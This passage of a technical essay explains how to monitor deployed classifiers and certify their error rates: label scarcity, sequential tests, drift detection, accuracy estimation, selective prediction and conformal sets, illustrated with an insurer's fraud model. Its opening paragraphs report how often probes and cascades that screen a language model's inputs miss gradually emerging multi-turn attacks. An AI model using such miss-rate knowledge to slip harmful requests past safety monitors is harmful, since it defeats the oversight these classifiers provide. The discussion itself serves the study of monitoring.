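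Other shifts were harder to fix. The training data included multi-turn conversations in which a harmful aim emerges gradually, yet the rolling probe still missed 26% of such attacks, compared with 14% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A simpler probe missed only 5%, but it flagged 75% of the harmless security conversations. These figures are imprecise, since the false alarm rates for harmless multi-turn conversations are all multiples of 1/61, which suggests that only 61 such conversations were tested.

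The researchers also built a cascade, in which the probe decides the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a language model. Passing 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than either classifier alone. The paper reports that such a cascade can beat Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The error bars were wide and mostly overlapped, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy. A cascade also depends on the probe being uncertain when it is wrong. A linear probe that has averaged away an attack may give the input a confidently low score and never pass it to the language model, so the probe's design had to change first. Google has deployed probes based on this work, but the error rates here come from test sets that the researchers assembled, some of them synthetic.

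## Monitoring a classifier when true labels are late or missing

If an insurer measured its fraud classifier's error rate as 2.4% at release a year ago, that rate applies to last year's claims. Fraudsters' methods and the company's claims form may have changed since. To measure the classifier's current error rate, the insurer needs to know which of this year's claims are fraudulent, but it often learns this late, for only some of the claims, or never.

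### Why labels are missing

*Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of late and missing labels. Experts may only have time to label a few cases. Nobody can observe what would have happened to a patient under a different treatment. A court that uses a classifier to predict reoffending may wait years to learn whether a prediction was right.

The insurer's main problem is selective labels, meaning that the decision determines which cases get a true label. Each month, investigators establish whether the 6,400 flagged claims are fraudulent, and the company pays the other 93,600 without checking them again. All the missed frauds are among the paid claims, so the company can calculate precision every month but not the false negative rate. This is why the gang in the earlier example that made up claims for lost phones did not show up in the insurer's monthly figures.

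Selective labels also affect the next model. If the developer refits the classifier on investigated claims alone, about 70% of the training cases will be fraudulent, compared with about 5% of all claims. If the developer instead counts every paid claim as honest, the new model will probably keep approving the gang's claims, as happened with the staged accidents that past investigators never caught. Banks have a similar problem because they never learn whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

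Relatively little research on monitoring addresses late or missing labels. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of academic and industry work, lists 45 publications that aim to detect falling performance but only eight that address missing or scarce labels.

### How many labels a check needs

Suppose an organisation accepts an error rate of 5% and wants to notice if it rises to 8%. It can label a random sample of recent cases and raise an alarm if too many are wrong. By the usual normal approximation, the sample size is

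n = [ z_α · √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) ]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₀ is 0.05 and p₁ is 0.08. For a 5% chance of a false alarm, z_α is 1.645, and for an 80% chance of detecting the rise, z_β is 0.84. These values give a sample of about 380 cases. The organisation would raise an alarm if 27 or more of them (about 7%) had the wrong label.

Detecting a smaller change takes far more labels, about 3,100 for a rise from 5% to 6%. Each group also needs its own set of labels, so an insurer that wanted to detect a rise to 8% in any one of ten product lines would need about 3,800 in total.

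The cases must be a random sample of everything the classifier labels. The insurer could not use 380 of its investigated claims as this sample, because about 30% of flags are wrong even in a good month.

### Checking continuously

An ordinary test's stated false alarm rate holds for only one look at the data. If the insurer ran a test with a 5% false alarm rate on fresh claims every month, and nothing had changed, it would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95¹²). Repeatedly testing a growing dataset also raises the chance of a false alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated this with a standard confidence limit set to be wrong 10% of the time. It performed as intended when they computed it once, but the chance of a false alarm soon passed 10% when they recomputed it after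 every new observation. Dividing the 10% among all the planned checks keeps the overall chance of a false alarm within 10% but makes the test much less sensitive.

Their alternative is a sequential test, which allows someone to look at the results at any time. It relies on a confidence sequence, a series of limits that all hold at once with a stated probability. The procedure is:

1. From the labelled test data at release, compute an upper limit U on the original error rate.
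2. Choose a tolerance ε, the largest increase that would not matter.
3. Each time a new label arrives, recompute a lower limit Lₜ on the average error rate since release.
4. Raise an alarm the first time that Lₜ exceeds U + ε.

If the increase is within the tolerance, an alarm can occur only when one of the limits is wrong. If the chance that U is wrong is at most 2.5%, and the chance that any of the lower limits is ever wrong is also at most 2.5%, then the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. The method also works when labels arrive late or in batches. Its results would be misleading, though, if true labels took longer to arrive for cases the classifier got wrong than for those it got right, as might happen with disputed claims.

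This protection makes the alarm less sensitive. In one of the paper's simulations, U was about 2.5 percentage points above the error rate measured on 1,000 test cases. With a tolerance of 5 points, the alarm therefore went off only when the lower limit on the new error rate was about 7.5 points above the old measurement.

A long good record can also hide a recent decline, because Lₜ refers to the average since release. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 5% of its first 10,000 labelled cases and on 12% after that. Its average error rate reaches 8% only after another 7,500 cases. One solution is to start a new test at regular intervals and respond to the first alarm from any of them. The guarantee then concerns the average time to a false alarm, which would be at least 100 months if the insurer processed its labels monthly and started a new 1% test each month.

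Large increases are easier to catch than small ones, which can go unnoticed for a long time. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that, for one monitoring scheme, the expected detection delay is inversely related to the size of the increase. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that monitoring detected only 11.3% of a small concept shift within 2,000 probes.

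### Drift alarms and real deterioration

Organisations that have no recent labels often monitor the inputs instead. A common tool for numerical features is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, the largest difference between two datasets in the share of values below any given point. If 30% of an insurer's claims last year came from policies less than a year old, and 42% did this month, the statistic for policy age is at least 0.12. The insurer can calculate it on the day the claims arrive.

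A statistically significant change in the inputs may have no practical importance. With 100,000 claims in each of two months, a difference of 0.6 percentage points is enough for significance at the 5% level. An insurer that tested hundreds of features would constantly find differences this large just because summer claims differ from winter ones.

Even obvious changes to a classifier's inputs can be harmless. Podkopaev and Ramdas distorted images of handwritten digits by blurring them, moving the digit or drawing a zigzag across it. All three distortions are easy to see, and moving the digit looks the least serious to a person, but it was the only one that consistently raised the classifier's error rate by more than the 10-point tolerance.

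In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict death within 14 days, then tested it on later patients in half-year steps. The data had changed, but the model's performance had hardly dropped.

They also found that methods for detecting shift can miss a change that makes classifiers less accurate. Classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard photo collection, do worse on a newer version called CIFAR-10.1. Given 50 of the newer images at a time, five detection methods raised an alarm in only 4% to 12% of trials. This is about the rate expected with no shift, since the researchers had set the methods to allow false alarms 10% of the time. Given 50 tissue images from unfamiliar hospitals, the same methods detected the shift in 23% to 89% of trials. The absence of an alarm is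 therefore weak evidence that a classifier still works, at least with small samples.

Nguyen and colleagues instead propose D3M, a method that draws many slightly different versions of a network's last layer and finds the one that disagrees most with the original on new inputs. It raises an alarm if this disagreement is unusually high compared with the same measurement on familiar data. D3M detected the decline on CIFAR-10.1 in 74% of trials and raised few alarms about the hospital records. On a small heart disease dataset, its detection rate averaged 69%, but with a standard deviation of 33 points between runs. An older method, Detectron, reached 83% on CIFAR-10.1, but it has to keep the training data and adjust a network for each check.

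Another option is to predict the classifier's errors. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, train a second model to estimate the classifier's error on each input, then monitor the share of cases with high estimated error. The second model doesn't have to be very accurate. In their tests it explained less than 30% of the variation in errors, yet after a shift it flagged 40% to 90% of the high-error cases, and usually no more than a quarter of the cases it flagged were wrong. The guarantee against false alarms assumes that wrongly flagged cases do not become more common in use. It does not protect against new kinds of error that the second model was not trained to predict.

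### Estimating accuracy from confidence

A classifier's own scores give a more direct estimate of its accuracy. If it gives a claim a 90% chance of being fraudulent and labels the claim fraudulent, the implied chance that the label is right is also 90%. If the scores are well calibrated, the average of these probabilities over a month equals the accuracy for that month. But a classifier that was well calibrated on old data may not be on new data.

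*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) introduces average thresholded confidence (ATC), a method that depends less on calibration. ATC uses labelled cases from before the shift to set a confidence threshold, chosen so that the share of those cases below it equals the classifier's error rate on them. For example, if the classifier is wrong on 2.4% of the cases and 2.4% have confidence below 0.71, the threshold is 0.71. The estimated error rate for a later month is the share of that month's cases below the threshold, so if 4% of new claims fall below 0.71, the estimate is 4%.

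The estimate is correct even if some cases below the threshold have right labels, as long as the same number of cases above it have wrong labels, because the two groups then cancel out. The threshold is chosen so that these numbers are equal on the old data, and the method assumes that they stay equal on the new data.

Garg and colleagues tested this on many image and text datasets. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between estimated and true accuracy:

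| New data | Average confidence | Average confidence, recalibrated on old data | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 8.0 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Newly collected ImageNet photographs | 18.1 | 6.0 | 2.2 |
| Corrupted ImageNet photographs | 24.6 | 8.5 | 2.5 |
| Satellite images | 33.5 | 12.8 | 2.7 |
| New subtypes of familiar objects | 41.7 | 29.9 | 20.1 |

The recalibration here was temperature scaling, which makes all scores more or less extreme by a single factor fitted to old data. The ATC figures also use recalibrated scores. The two middle columns show calibration under shift as the gap between average stated confidence and actual accuracy. A calibration error calculated bin by bin would be at least as large. Recalibrating on old data narrowed the gap in every row but still left up to 30 points.

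ATC was accurate to within three points for most of these shifts, which would be good enough for many purposes. It was off by 20 points when the photographs showed subtypes missing from the training data, such as a new kind of chair. An organisation without labels would not know which kind of shift it faced.

ATC could miss the rise in errors caused by the phone gang. The insurer's classifier had labelled all phone claims honest. If it did so with high confidence, the gang's 1,900 extra frauds would all be wrong labels above ATC's confidence threshold. The true error rate would rise from 2.4% to 4.3%, but the ATC estimate would stay at 2.4%.

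### The suitability filter

The suitability filter turns an accuracy estimate into a decision about whether a classifier is safe to use on a new set of cases. Pouget and colleagues designed it for a provider who has labelled data and a user who has only unlabelled data. It has five steps:

1. The provider and user agree on a margin m, the largest acceptable drop in accuracy.
2. The provider runs the classifier on a separate labelled dataset and records signals such as its highest class probability and the gap between its top two classes. The standard version uses 12 signals.
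3. From these signals, the provider fits a logistic regression that estimates the probability that each label is correct.
4. The provider applies the regression to the ordinary test data and to the user's data. The average probability on each is its estimated accuracy.
5. A statistical test compares the two averages. If the user's accuracy is convincingly above the test accuracy minus m, the filter returns "suitable". Otherwise it returns "inconclusive".

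The test in the last step is a one-sided Welch's t-test, which allows the two datasets to have different variances:

t = (a_user − a_test + m) / √( s²_user/n_user + s²_test/n_test )

Here a is the estimated accuracy, s is the standard deviation of the individual probabilities, and n is the number of cases. Suppose the insurer estimates an accuracy of 97.6% on its test claims and 97.1% on new ones. The margin is one percentage point, and the standard deviation is 0.08 in both sets. With 5,000 claims in each set, t is about 3.1, above the 1.645 needed at the 5% level, so the result is "suitable". With 500 in each, t is 1.0, and the result is "inconclusive".

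The test sensibly takes as its null hypothesis that the classifier has become unacceptably worse, so the filter gives no approval when there is too little data. A drift test with too little data raises no alarm, which a careless reader might take as evidence that nothing is wrong.

Pouget and colleagues ran nearly 29,000 comparisons on satellite images, using a margin of zero. The filter never returned "suitable" in the about 8,400 comparisons where accuracy was more than three points lower on the user's data, though it occasionally did for smaller drops. When accuracy was more than three points higher, it returned "suitable" over 80% of the time. These results are encouraging, but they are much weaker evidence than 29,000 independent trials would be, because the comparisons reuse the same 46 sets of images and three trained models in different combinations.

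The filter also depends on calibration. Its guarantee of at most 5% false approvals holds only if the estimated probabilities are right on average for both datasets, or if the provider corrects for the difference. The correction changes the margin to

m′ = m + Δ_test − Δ_user

where Δ is estimated accuracy minus true accuracy. Suppose the regression is right on average for test claims but estimates 97% for new claims when the truth is 94%. With m at one point, m′ is minus two points, so the estimated accuracy on new claims would have to be at least two points higher than on the test claims.

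To calculate Δ_user, the provider needs labels from the user. If the classifier is about 95% accurate, a random sample of 400 labeled cases would give Δ_user to within roughly two points, twice the insurer's margin. The same 400 labels would be enough to test directly for a rise in error from 5% to 8%. The filter therefore saves labels only if one correction can be reused for many later checks, which works only while the calibration error stays about the same. Pouget and colleagues did not make this correction in their experiments, and they say the method covers covariate shift but not other kinds, such as label shift.

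### Why some cases have to be labelled

No improvement in these methods can remove the need for true labels altogether. The insurer could receive exactly the same 100,000 claims in two different months, with 100 of the claims for lost phones fraudulent in the first month and 2,000 in the second. A program given only the claims, the scores and the labels that the classifier assigned would receive the same data in both months, so it would have to give the same result. If it raised an alarm in the second month, it would also raise a false one in the first. Adding randomness to the program wouldn't help, because the probability of an alarm would still be the same in both months.

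Garg and colleagues prove that one can work out the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier on a new distribution without labels only if assumptions about the shift determine how the new labels depend on the inputs. This is true even for someone who perfectly knows the old distribution of inputs and labels and the new distribution of inputs. Different assumptions can give different accuracies for the same data.

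A simplified example shows how much a classifier's estimated error rate can depend on the type of shift assumed. Suppose 10% of an insurer's claims are fraudulent, and receipts are missing from 80% of fraudulent claims and 20% of honest ones. The classifier flags every claim without a receipt, so its error rate is 20%. Claims without receipts then rise from 26% of the total to 44%. If this is covariate shift, and such claims are as likely to be fraudulent as before, the error rate is now 32%. If it is label shift, the share of fraud has risen from 10% to 40%, and the error rate is still 20%. The insurer cannot tell from the unlabelled claims which type of shift occurred.

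Investigating a small random sample of claims can settle the question. For its real classifier, the insurer could investigate all 6,400 flagged claims as usual and add 500 chosen at random from the 93,600 it would otherwise pay. Each of the 500 would represent about 187 of those claims. As calculated earlier, such a sample contains only two or three frauds in a normal month. After the phone gang started, it would contain about 13, which scales up to around 2,400 missed frauds.

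This adds about 8% to the number of investigations, and nearly all of the extra ones concern honest customers. The insurer can reduce the burden by sampling more heavily where a drift monitor or disagreement between models indicates a possible problem, as long as every paid claim keeps a known, nonzero chance of selection and the calculation accounts for the different chances. Label-free monitoring is still useful for guiding this sampling and for giving early warning before the labels arrive.

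### When to recalibrate or retrain

An organisation that finds a decline in performance can recalibrate the classifier or retrain it. Recalibration adjusts the scores to match recent outcomes but leaves the ranking of cases essentially unchanged. Retraining fits a new model, which can improve the ranking but takes more resources and causes churn (changes in the predictions for individual cases).

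Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, compared update policies on 1.35 million loans issued between 2007 and 2018. Their classifier predicted which loans would default. They trained it on loans from before 2010 and evaluated it each year from 2010 to 2018, charging 5 units for retraining and 1 for recalibration:

| Policy | Average AUROC | Average calibration error | Volatility | Reported cost |
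|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.042 | 9 |
| Retrain every year | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 45 |
| Update after drift | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.029 | 12 |

AUROC measures how well the scores rank the cases. Volatility is the average yearly change in AUROC plus the average yearly change in calibration error, counting both improvements and declines as positive.

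The drift-based policy compares each year's inputs with those of recent years. If the difference is small, it does nothing. If the difference is moderate, it recalibrates only when labelled outcomes show a high calibration error. If the difference is large, it retrains, and also recalibrates if the outcomes show a problem with calibration or ranking. Over the nine years, it retrained once and recalibrated twice.

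Yearly recalibration reduced the average calibration error by about a quarter and, as expected, did not improve the ranking. It also made performance more volatile than leaving the model alone. Rahman and Tabassum think the yearly corrections were too sensitive to noise. Another possible reason is that each correction used the previous year's defaults and was therefore a year behind.

The drift-based policy achieved more than half the AUROC improvement of yearly retraining at a much lower cost. The exact saving is unclear because, at the stated prices, one retraining and two recalibrations should cost 7, not the reported 12. Including 5 for initial training would explain the difference, but then the model with no updates should have cost 5, not 0.

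The paper's main claim, that the drift-based policy was the most stable, is less convincing. The researchers chose the policy's drift thresholds using the same nine years they evaluated it on, and the confidence intervals for volatility overlap heavily (0.026 to 0.069 for this policy and 0.028 to 0.066 for yearly retraining). Low volatility is also a doubtful goal by itself, since a model that performed equally badly every year would have no volatility. The researchers preferred the least volatile version of the policy, even though a version with one fewer recalibration had a lower average calibration error (0.026 instead of 0.032).

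For the insurer, the results support recalibrating when the scores no longer match the frequency of fraud but still rank claims well, and retraining when the ranking gets worse. Both decisions require labels. Rahman and Tabassum assumed that every outcome was available at the end of the year, although a loan issued in December can default much later. Their data also include only granted loans, so the study cannot show how the policies would have performed on rejected applicants.

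## Certified error rates and the option to abstain

Monitoring can show that a classifier has become less accurate, but customers and auditors often want a promise about its error rate in advance. That promise is easier to keep if the classifier doesn't have to label every case. In selective prediction, a classifier gives a label only when a reliability score is high enough, and otherwise abstains and passes the case to a person or another system. A statistical certificate can then put an upper bound on the error rate among the labeled cases, as long as new cases resemble those used to calculate the bound.

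### Trading coverage for accuracy

A selective predictor needs a reliability score s(x) for each case and a threshold t on that score. (This threshold is separate from the 0.5 that divides fraudulent claims from honest ones.) Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, describe the result with two quantities:

coverage = P( s(x) ≥ t )

selective error = P( the label is wrong | s(x) ≥ t )

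Suppose the insurer's classifier abstains on the 5,000 claims a month with the lowest reliability scores, and these include 1,500 of its 2,400 errors. Coverage is 95%, and the selective error is 900 out of 95,000, or 0.95%. Raising t usually lowers both numbers.

Geifman and El-Yaniv applied this to a neural network that was wrong on about 6.5% of the small photographs in CIFAR-10. They set several error limits, each to hold with 99.9% confidence, and tested the results on photographs they had kept back:

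| Error limit | Error among answered photographs | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.9% | 96% |
| 3% | 2.6% | 90% |
| 2% | 1.5% | 85% |
| 1% | 0.9% | 79% |

Removing the first errors requires few abstentions, but the number needed per error then rises. At the 1% error limit, the network abstained on about 21% of the photographs, roughly three in four of which it would have labelled correctly.

The reliability score only has to rank cases well, so it doesn't need to be calibrated. For the table, Geifman and El-Yaniv used the network's highest class probability as the score. On ImageNet, this gave an error of 10% at 60% coverage. A more elaborate score, based on rerunning the network with random parts switched off, gave an error of more than 20%.

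*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) distinguishes two ways to choose the threshold. One fixes the error limit and maximises coverage, which suits an organisation that has promised an error rate. The other fixes the coverage and minimises the error, which suits one whose reviewers can handle only a limited number of cases.

### The binomial certificate

To certify a selective error below some limit α, a tester takes n randomly chosen cases that the classifier answered, finds their true labels, and counts the errors, E. If the true error rate is p, the probability of seeing E errors or fewer is

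F(E; n, p) = Σᵢ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, with i running from 0 to E

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n cases are wrong. For any E below n, F falls steadily from 1 to 0 as p rises, because a worse classifier is less likely to make so few errors. F therefore equals a chosen small probability γ, such as 5%, at exactly one value of p, called the Clopper-Pearson upper limit, U. If the true error rate were above U, the chance of a result this good would be less than γ.

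The tester grants the certificate if U is at most α. Since F falls as p rises, this is the same as checking that

F(E; n, α) ≤ γ

Let e* be the largest number of errors that passes this check. A classifier whose true error rate is above α has a smaller chance of making e* errors or fewer than one whose rate is exactly α, and that chance is already at most γ. A classifier that exceeds the limit therefore gets a false certificate at most 5% of the time. (This does not mean that a certified classifier has a 95% chance of being within the limit, which would also depend on how many bad classifiers people submit for testing.)

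The test needs the fewest cases when the classifier makes no errors. Only the first term of the sum then remains, so for a 10% limit the condition is 0.9ⁿ ≤ 0.05. The left side is 0.052 with 28 cases and 0.047 with 29. The tester therefore needs at least 29 answered cases, all classified correctly, to certify an error rate below 10% at 95% confidence. One error raises the minimum to 46 cases, and two raise it to 61. The earlier figure of 4,600 failure-free uses comes from the same formula with stricter values.

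Collecting only the minimum number of labelled cases is risky. Priye and colleagues consider a classifier that answers half of all cases and is never wrong, tested on 58 labelled cases. The tester can expect 29 answered cases, but the chance of getting at least 29 is only about 55%, and with fewer the classifier cannot be certified even though it makes no errors.

The calculation also assumes that the tester chose the threshold t before seeing the labels. Someone who tries 50 thresholds on the same labels and reports the best one may have picked one that did well by chance. *Learn then Test* (2021) provides a remedy that Priye and colleagues also use. The tester orders the thresholds from strictest to loosest in advance, tests them in that order, stops at the first failure, and keeps the last one that passed. A false certificate is possible only if the first threshold in the list whose true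 error rate exceeds the limit passes its test, which happens with probability at most γ. The tester can therefore use the full 5% for every test.

### When a good classifier fails to get a certificate

A classifier can be certified for its overall error rate and still have a high error rate on one group of cases. The insurer's classifier is wrong on 2.4% of all claims and would easily meet a 10% limit, but about 30% of its fraud flags are wrong. A customer under investigation would care about the second figure. An organisation may therefore want a separate certificate for each label, product or group of patients.

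Priye and colleagues (September 2026) calculate how often the available data would be enough for such certificates. They define availability as the probability, F(e*; n, r), that a classifier with true error rate r passes the test. In 432 simulated settings, the formula differed from the observed pass rate by less than 0.1 percentage points on average.

The next table shows how many answered cases each group needs for an 80% chance of passing with a 10% limit. The chance that any certificate is false is at most 5%, so with 50 groups each test may have only a 0.1% chance of producing a false certificate.

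| Number of groups | True error rate | Answered cases needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 179 |
| 5 | 5% | 287 |
| 50 | 5% | 450 |
| 500 | 5% | 600 |
| 50 | 9% | 13,407 |

With one group and 179 cases, the classifier passes if it makes at most 11 errors, and it will make about nine on average. Testing fifty groups with a 5% error rate requires 22,500 labelled cases in all. If their error rate is 9%, it requires about 670,000, or nearly seven months of the insurer's claims.

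A small gap between the true error rate and the limit increases the required sample size much more than a large number of groups does. In the sample size formula from the discussion of monitoring, the number of groups affects only the first z value, which rises from 1.645 for one group to 3.09 for fifty. The gap is squared in the denominator, so reducing it from five percentage points to one multiplies the sample size by roughly 25 (the exact figure is about 30). In the table, each tenfold increase in the number of groups, from five onwards, adds only about 150 cases per group.

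An organisation that cannot certify a group may therefore gain more from lowering the group's error rate than from reducing the number of groups. Abstaining more often can lower the error rate, but it also leaves fewer answered cases for the test.

Small groups can also be merged. Priye and colleagues wrote a program that chooses which groups to merge so that certificates cover as many cases as possible. Given the true error rates, it covered 15.7 percentage points more cases on average than a simple rule that made the merged groups about equally large. With estimated rates, the gain fell to 0.5 points, partly because the program chose merges that looked good by chance. In a second set of simulations, the program used half of the planning data to propose merges and the other half to choose between them. This gained 6.0 points over the simple rule but only 2.1 over merging in random order,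 where the median gain was zero. Dividing the permitted 5% or 10% unevenly among the groups gained about one point without weakening the guarantee.

These gains seem too small to justify merging groups that an auditor needs to see separately. On HWU64, a collection of requests to a digital assistant in 18 subject areas, forbidding merges across areas lowered coverage by 17 to 25 points and left an average of fewer than six areas with any certified group. That is a poor result, but a certificate covering motor and travel claims together would not help a regulator who had asked about travel claims.

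The researchers also tested four existing models in other fields. The table shows the share of cases each model could answer under a certificate, with either one certificate for all cases or separate certificates for each group. Precision is the share of answered cases that were right.

| Task | Groups | Coverage at 80% precision, one certificate / separate | Coverage at 90% precision, one certificate / separate |
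|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls by a language model | 4 | 79% / 41% | 17% / 9% |
| Blocking toxic comments | 5 | 100% / 91% | 97% / 85% |
| Classifying skin lesions | 7 | 100% / 72% | 52% / 46% |
| Recommending films | 18 | 65% / 47% | 32% / 4% |

A guarantee that covers 4% of recommendations is valid but not very useful. Adding groups does not always lower coverage, because each group can have its own threshold. With two groups, the film recommender's coverage at 80% precision rose from 65% to 79%. Each row describes a single trained model, so another model for the same task could give quite different figures.

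### Certificates after a shift

The binomial test assumes that the labelled cases and future cases come from the same distribution. Priye and colleagues tested what happens when this assumption fails, using CLINC150, another collection of requests to a digital assistant. Some of its requests are out of scope, meaning they match none of the tasks the assistant supports. The classifier was supposed to be right on at least 90% of the requests it answered, but its precision fell to 75.3% when the researchers raised the out-of-scope share to 30% and left the thresholds unchanged.

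This is a label shift, and reweighting can correct it. The exact version discards some of the old labelled cases at random until the rest match the new mix of in-scope and out-of-scope requests, then repeats the certification. Precision rose to 93.5%, but the classifier answered only 45.5% of requests. The exact version requires knowing how the mix has changed. When the researchers estimated the change with a program trained to tell old requests from new ones, the classifier answered 68.7% of requests, but its precision was 86.7%, below the target.

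To create a concept shift, they turned some confident, correct answers into errors without changing the requests. Reweighting by features cannot help because every kind of request is as common as before, so all the weights equal one. As with the claims for lost phones, only new labels can reveal the change. When the shift affected 5% of these answers, certifying again with new labels restored precision to 91.3% at a coverage of 51.7%. At 10%, no run produced a certificate, so the classifier abstained on every request.

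An organisation may not notice such a shift before many customers are affected. The low detection rate mentioned earlier, 11.3% within 2,000 probes, was for a shift of 2.5%. The monitor labelled 5% of the traffic, so if the probes were ordinary requests, it had only about 100 labels. Even a single test would need over 500 labels, by the sample size formula, to have a good chance of detecting a rise in errors from 5% to 7.5%. A certificate should therefore have an expiry date, after which the organisation has to collect new labels.

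### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a different kind of guarantee. Instead of abstaining, the program returns a set of labels that contains the correct one with a stated probability, such as 99%. The usual version works like this:

1. Take n labelled cases that played no part in fitting the classifier.
2. For each, compute how badly the true label fits the classifier's output. A simple measure is one minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true label.
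3. Sort these misfit scores and find the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. Call it q.
4. For a new case, return every label whose misfit score is at most q.

Suppose the insurer uses 999 labelled claims and sets α to 1%. It takes the 990th smallest score, say 0.6, as the cutoff. A new claim with a fraud probability of 0.8 has misfit scores of 0.2 for "fraudulent" and 0.8 for "honest", so the program returns only "fraudulent". If the fraud probability is 0.55, the scores are 0.45 and 0.55, so the program returns both labels and an investigator has to decide.

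If the new claim is another draw from the same source, its true label's misfit score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it is among the lowest 990 is 99%. Ties don't weaken this guarantee. The argument works for any classifier, though a bad one will often return both labels.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that the cases would be just as probable in any other order. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition, but last year's claims and this year's don't if fraudsters have changed their methods.

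In conformal prediction, "coverage" means the probability that the prediction set contains the true label, not the share of cases answered. A coverage guarantee therefore limits the error rate over all cases, and the rate among answered cases can be higher. With two classes, a set containing both labels is always right, so all the errors fall on the other sets. If errors occur on 1% of all claims and only 20% get a single label, up to 5% of those single labels could be wrong.

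The guarantee is also an average over all cases, so even the program that labels every claim "honest" would meet a 95% target. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example of a model that has memorised 90% of cases and fails on the rest. Ideally the probability would hold for every possible input, but with finite data and without strong assumptions, a method can generally achieve this only by returning very large sets.

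Zhou and colleagues propose a compromise for organisations that have an old model, a changed population and a few new labels. Fraud detection is one of their motivating examples. They divide the new labelled cases into two parts, using the first to train an "audit" model to predict whether the old model was right and the second for conformal calibration.

With two classes, if the old model labels a claim fraudulent and the audit model gives that label a 70% chance of being right, the new fraud probability is 70%. If the audit model gives it a 30% chance, "honest" becomes the more probable label. A variant keeps the old model's probabilities but sorts cases by the audit model's estimate, and guarantees the stated rate separately for cases above and below several cut-offs.

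The average guarantee holds however the old data differ from the new, because the calibration uses only new cases, and it holds even if the audit model is poor. The researchers tested the method on artificial data with 200 to 5,000 new labels and on tissue images with 200 to 2,000. In both, 10% of the new population differed from the old. All the methods met the 90% target on average, but ordinary conformal prediction fell well short on cases where the old model was unreliable. The audited versions did better on those cases without making the prediction sets much larger on average. Retraining the old model on the same few labels also helped, at least on the artificial data, but gave unnecessarily large sets.

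The gain on difficult cases depends on the audit model, which is hard to train with very few labels, especially since some must be kept for calibration. An insurer would also have to repeat the process when fraud changes again, because the labels it had already collected would no longer match incoming claims.

### Guarantees for single predictions

A certificate or conformal set limits how often errors occur but cannot establish that a particular answer is right. *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) studies learners that can establish that a particular answer is right, but only under much stronger assumptions. The learner considers every rule of a given type that makes no errors on the training data. If all these rules give a new case the same label, it returns that label with a guarantee that it is correct, and otherwise it abstains.

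Suppose fraud depended only on whether the amount claimed was above some unknown limit. In the training data, every claim up to £4,000 is honest and every claim from £5,000 is fraudulent. The limit must lie between those two amounts, so the learner can classify a claim for £3,000 or £6,500 with certainty but has to abstain on one for £4,600.

The guarantee requires the true rule to be one of those under consideration. If it is, it is among the rules that make no errors on the training data, so any label on which all those rules agree must be correct. This reasoning does not depend on how common each kind of claim is, so the guarantee holds under any covariate shift, even if the new cases do not overlap with the old ones, although the learner may then abstain far more often.

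The learner can also attach a radius to its answer. The £6,500 claim is £1,500 away from the nearest amount to which the rules give different labels. If a fraudster changed the amount by less than £1,500, the learner's label is still correct for the original claim. Randomised smoothing guarantees only that a label stays the same, whereas this radius also guarantees that the label is correct.

Real insurance claims violate the assumption, because honest and fraudulent claims can have identical features. Concept shift violates it too, because the true rule has changed. Balcan and colleagues extend the method to rules with some errors on the training data, but they then guarantee only that the answer agrees with every rule whose error is below a chosen tolerance. They also leave open how to run the method efficiently for neural networks. For now, binomial certificates are more practical for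 an insurer.

### Do reviewers correct the errors?

Abstaining may only move errors to the people who receive the difficult cases. In *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026), the classifier was wrong on about 1,425 of some 5,000 clinical texts. With an added check, it answered 72.3% of the texts and got about 564 of those wrong. The other 861 errors were among the 1,385 texts it passed on for review. The paper describes this as deferral, not correction, and its scenario for what reviewers would achieve is hypothetical.

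Abstaining reduces the total number of errors only if reviewers are more accurate on the referred cases than the classifier would have been. In the orthopaedic study, the classifier was right on only 38% of the referred texts, so reviewers would not have to be very good to improve on it. The insurer's classifier would have been right on 3,500 (70%) of the 5,000 claims it abstained on. Investigators with 90% accuracy on those claims would reduce the month's errors from 2,400 to 1,400, while 70% accuracy would take up their time and leave the total unchanged.

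Researchers often estimate this benefit from decisions that people made without any AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested whether people behave the same way when they know an AI has declined to answer. They asked 259 American clinicians to treat hospital patients described in short case reports. The patients had acute respiratory failure, which could be due to pneumonia, heart failure, a chronic lung disease, or several of these.

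Each clinician first treated three patients without AI, then six with it. One randomly chosen group saw all the AI's predictions. The other saw a message that the model deferred to them wherever its prediction was wrong, and in a few places where it was right. For these difficult predictions, the results were:

| | Correct treatment decisions | Unnecessary treatments | Missed treatments |
|---|---|---|---|
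| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| AI's prediction shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| AI abstained | 55% | 41% | 42% |

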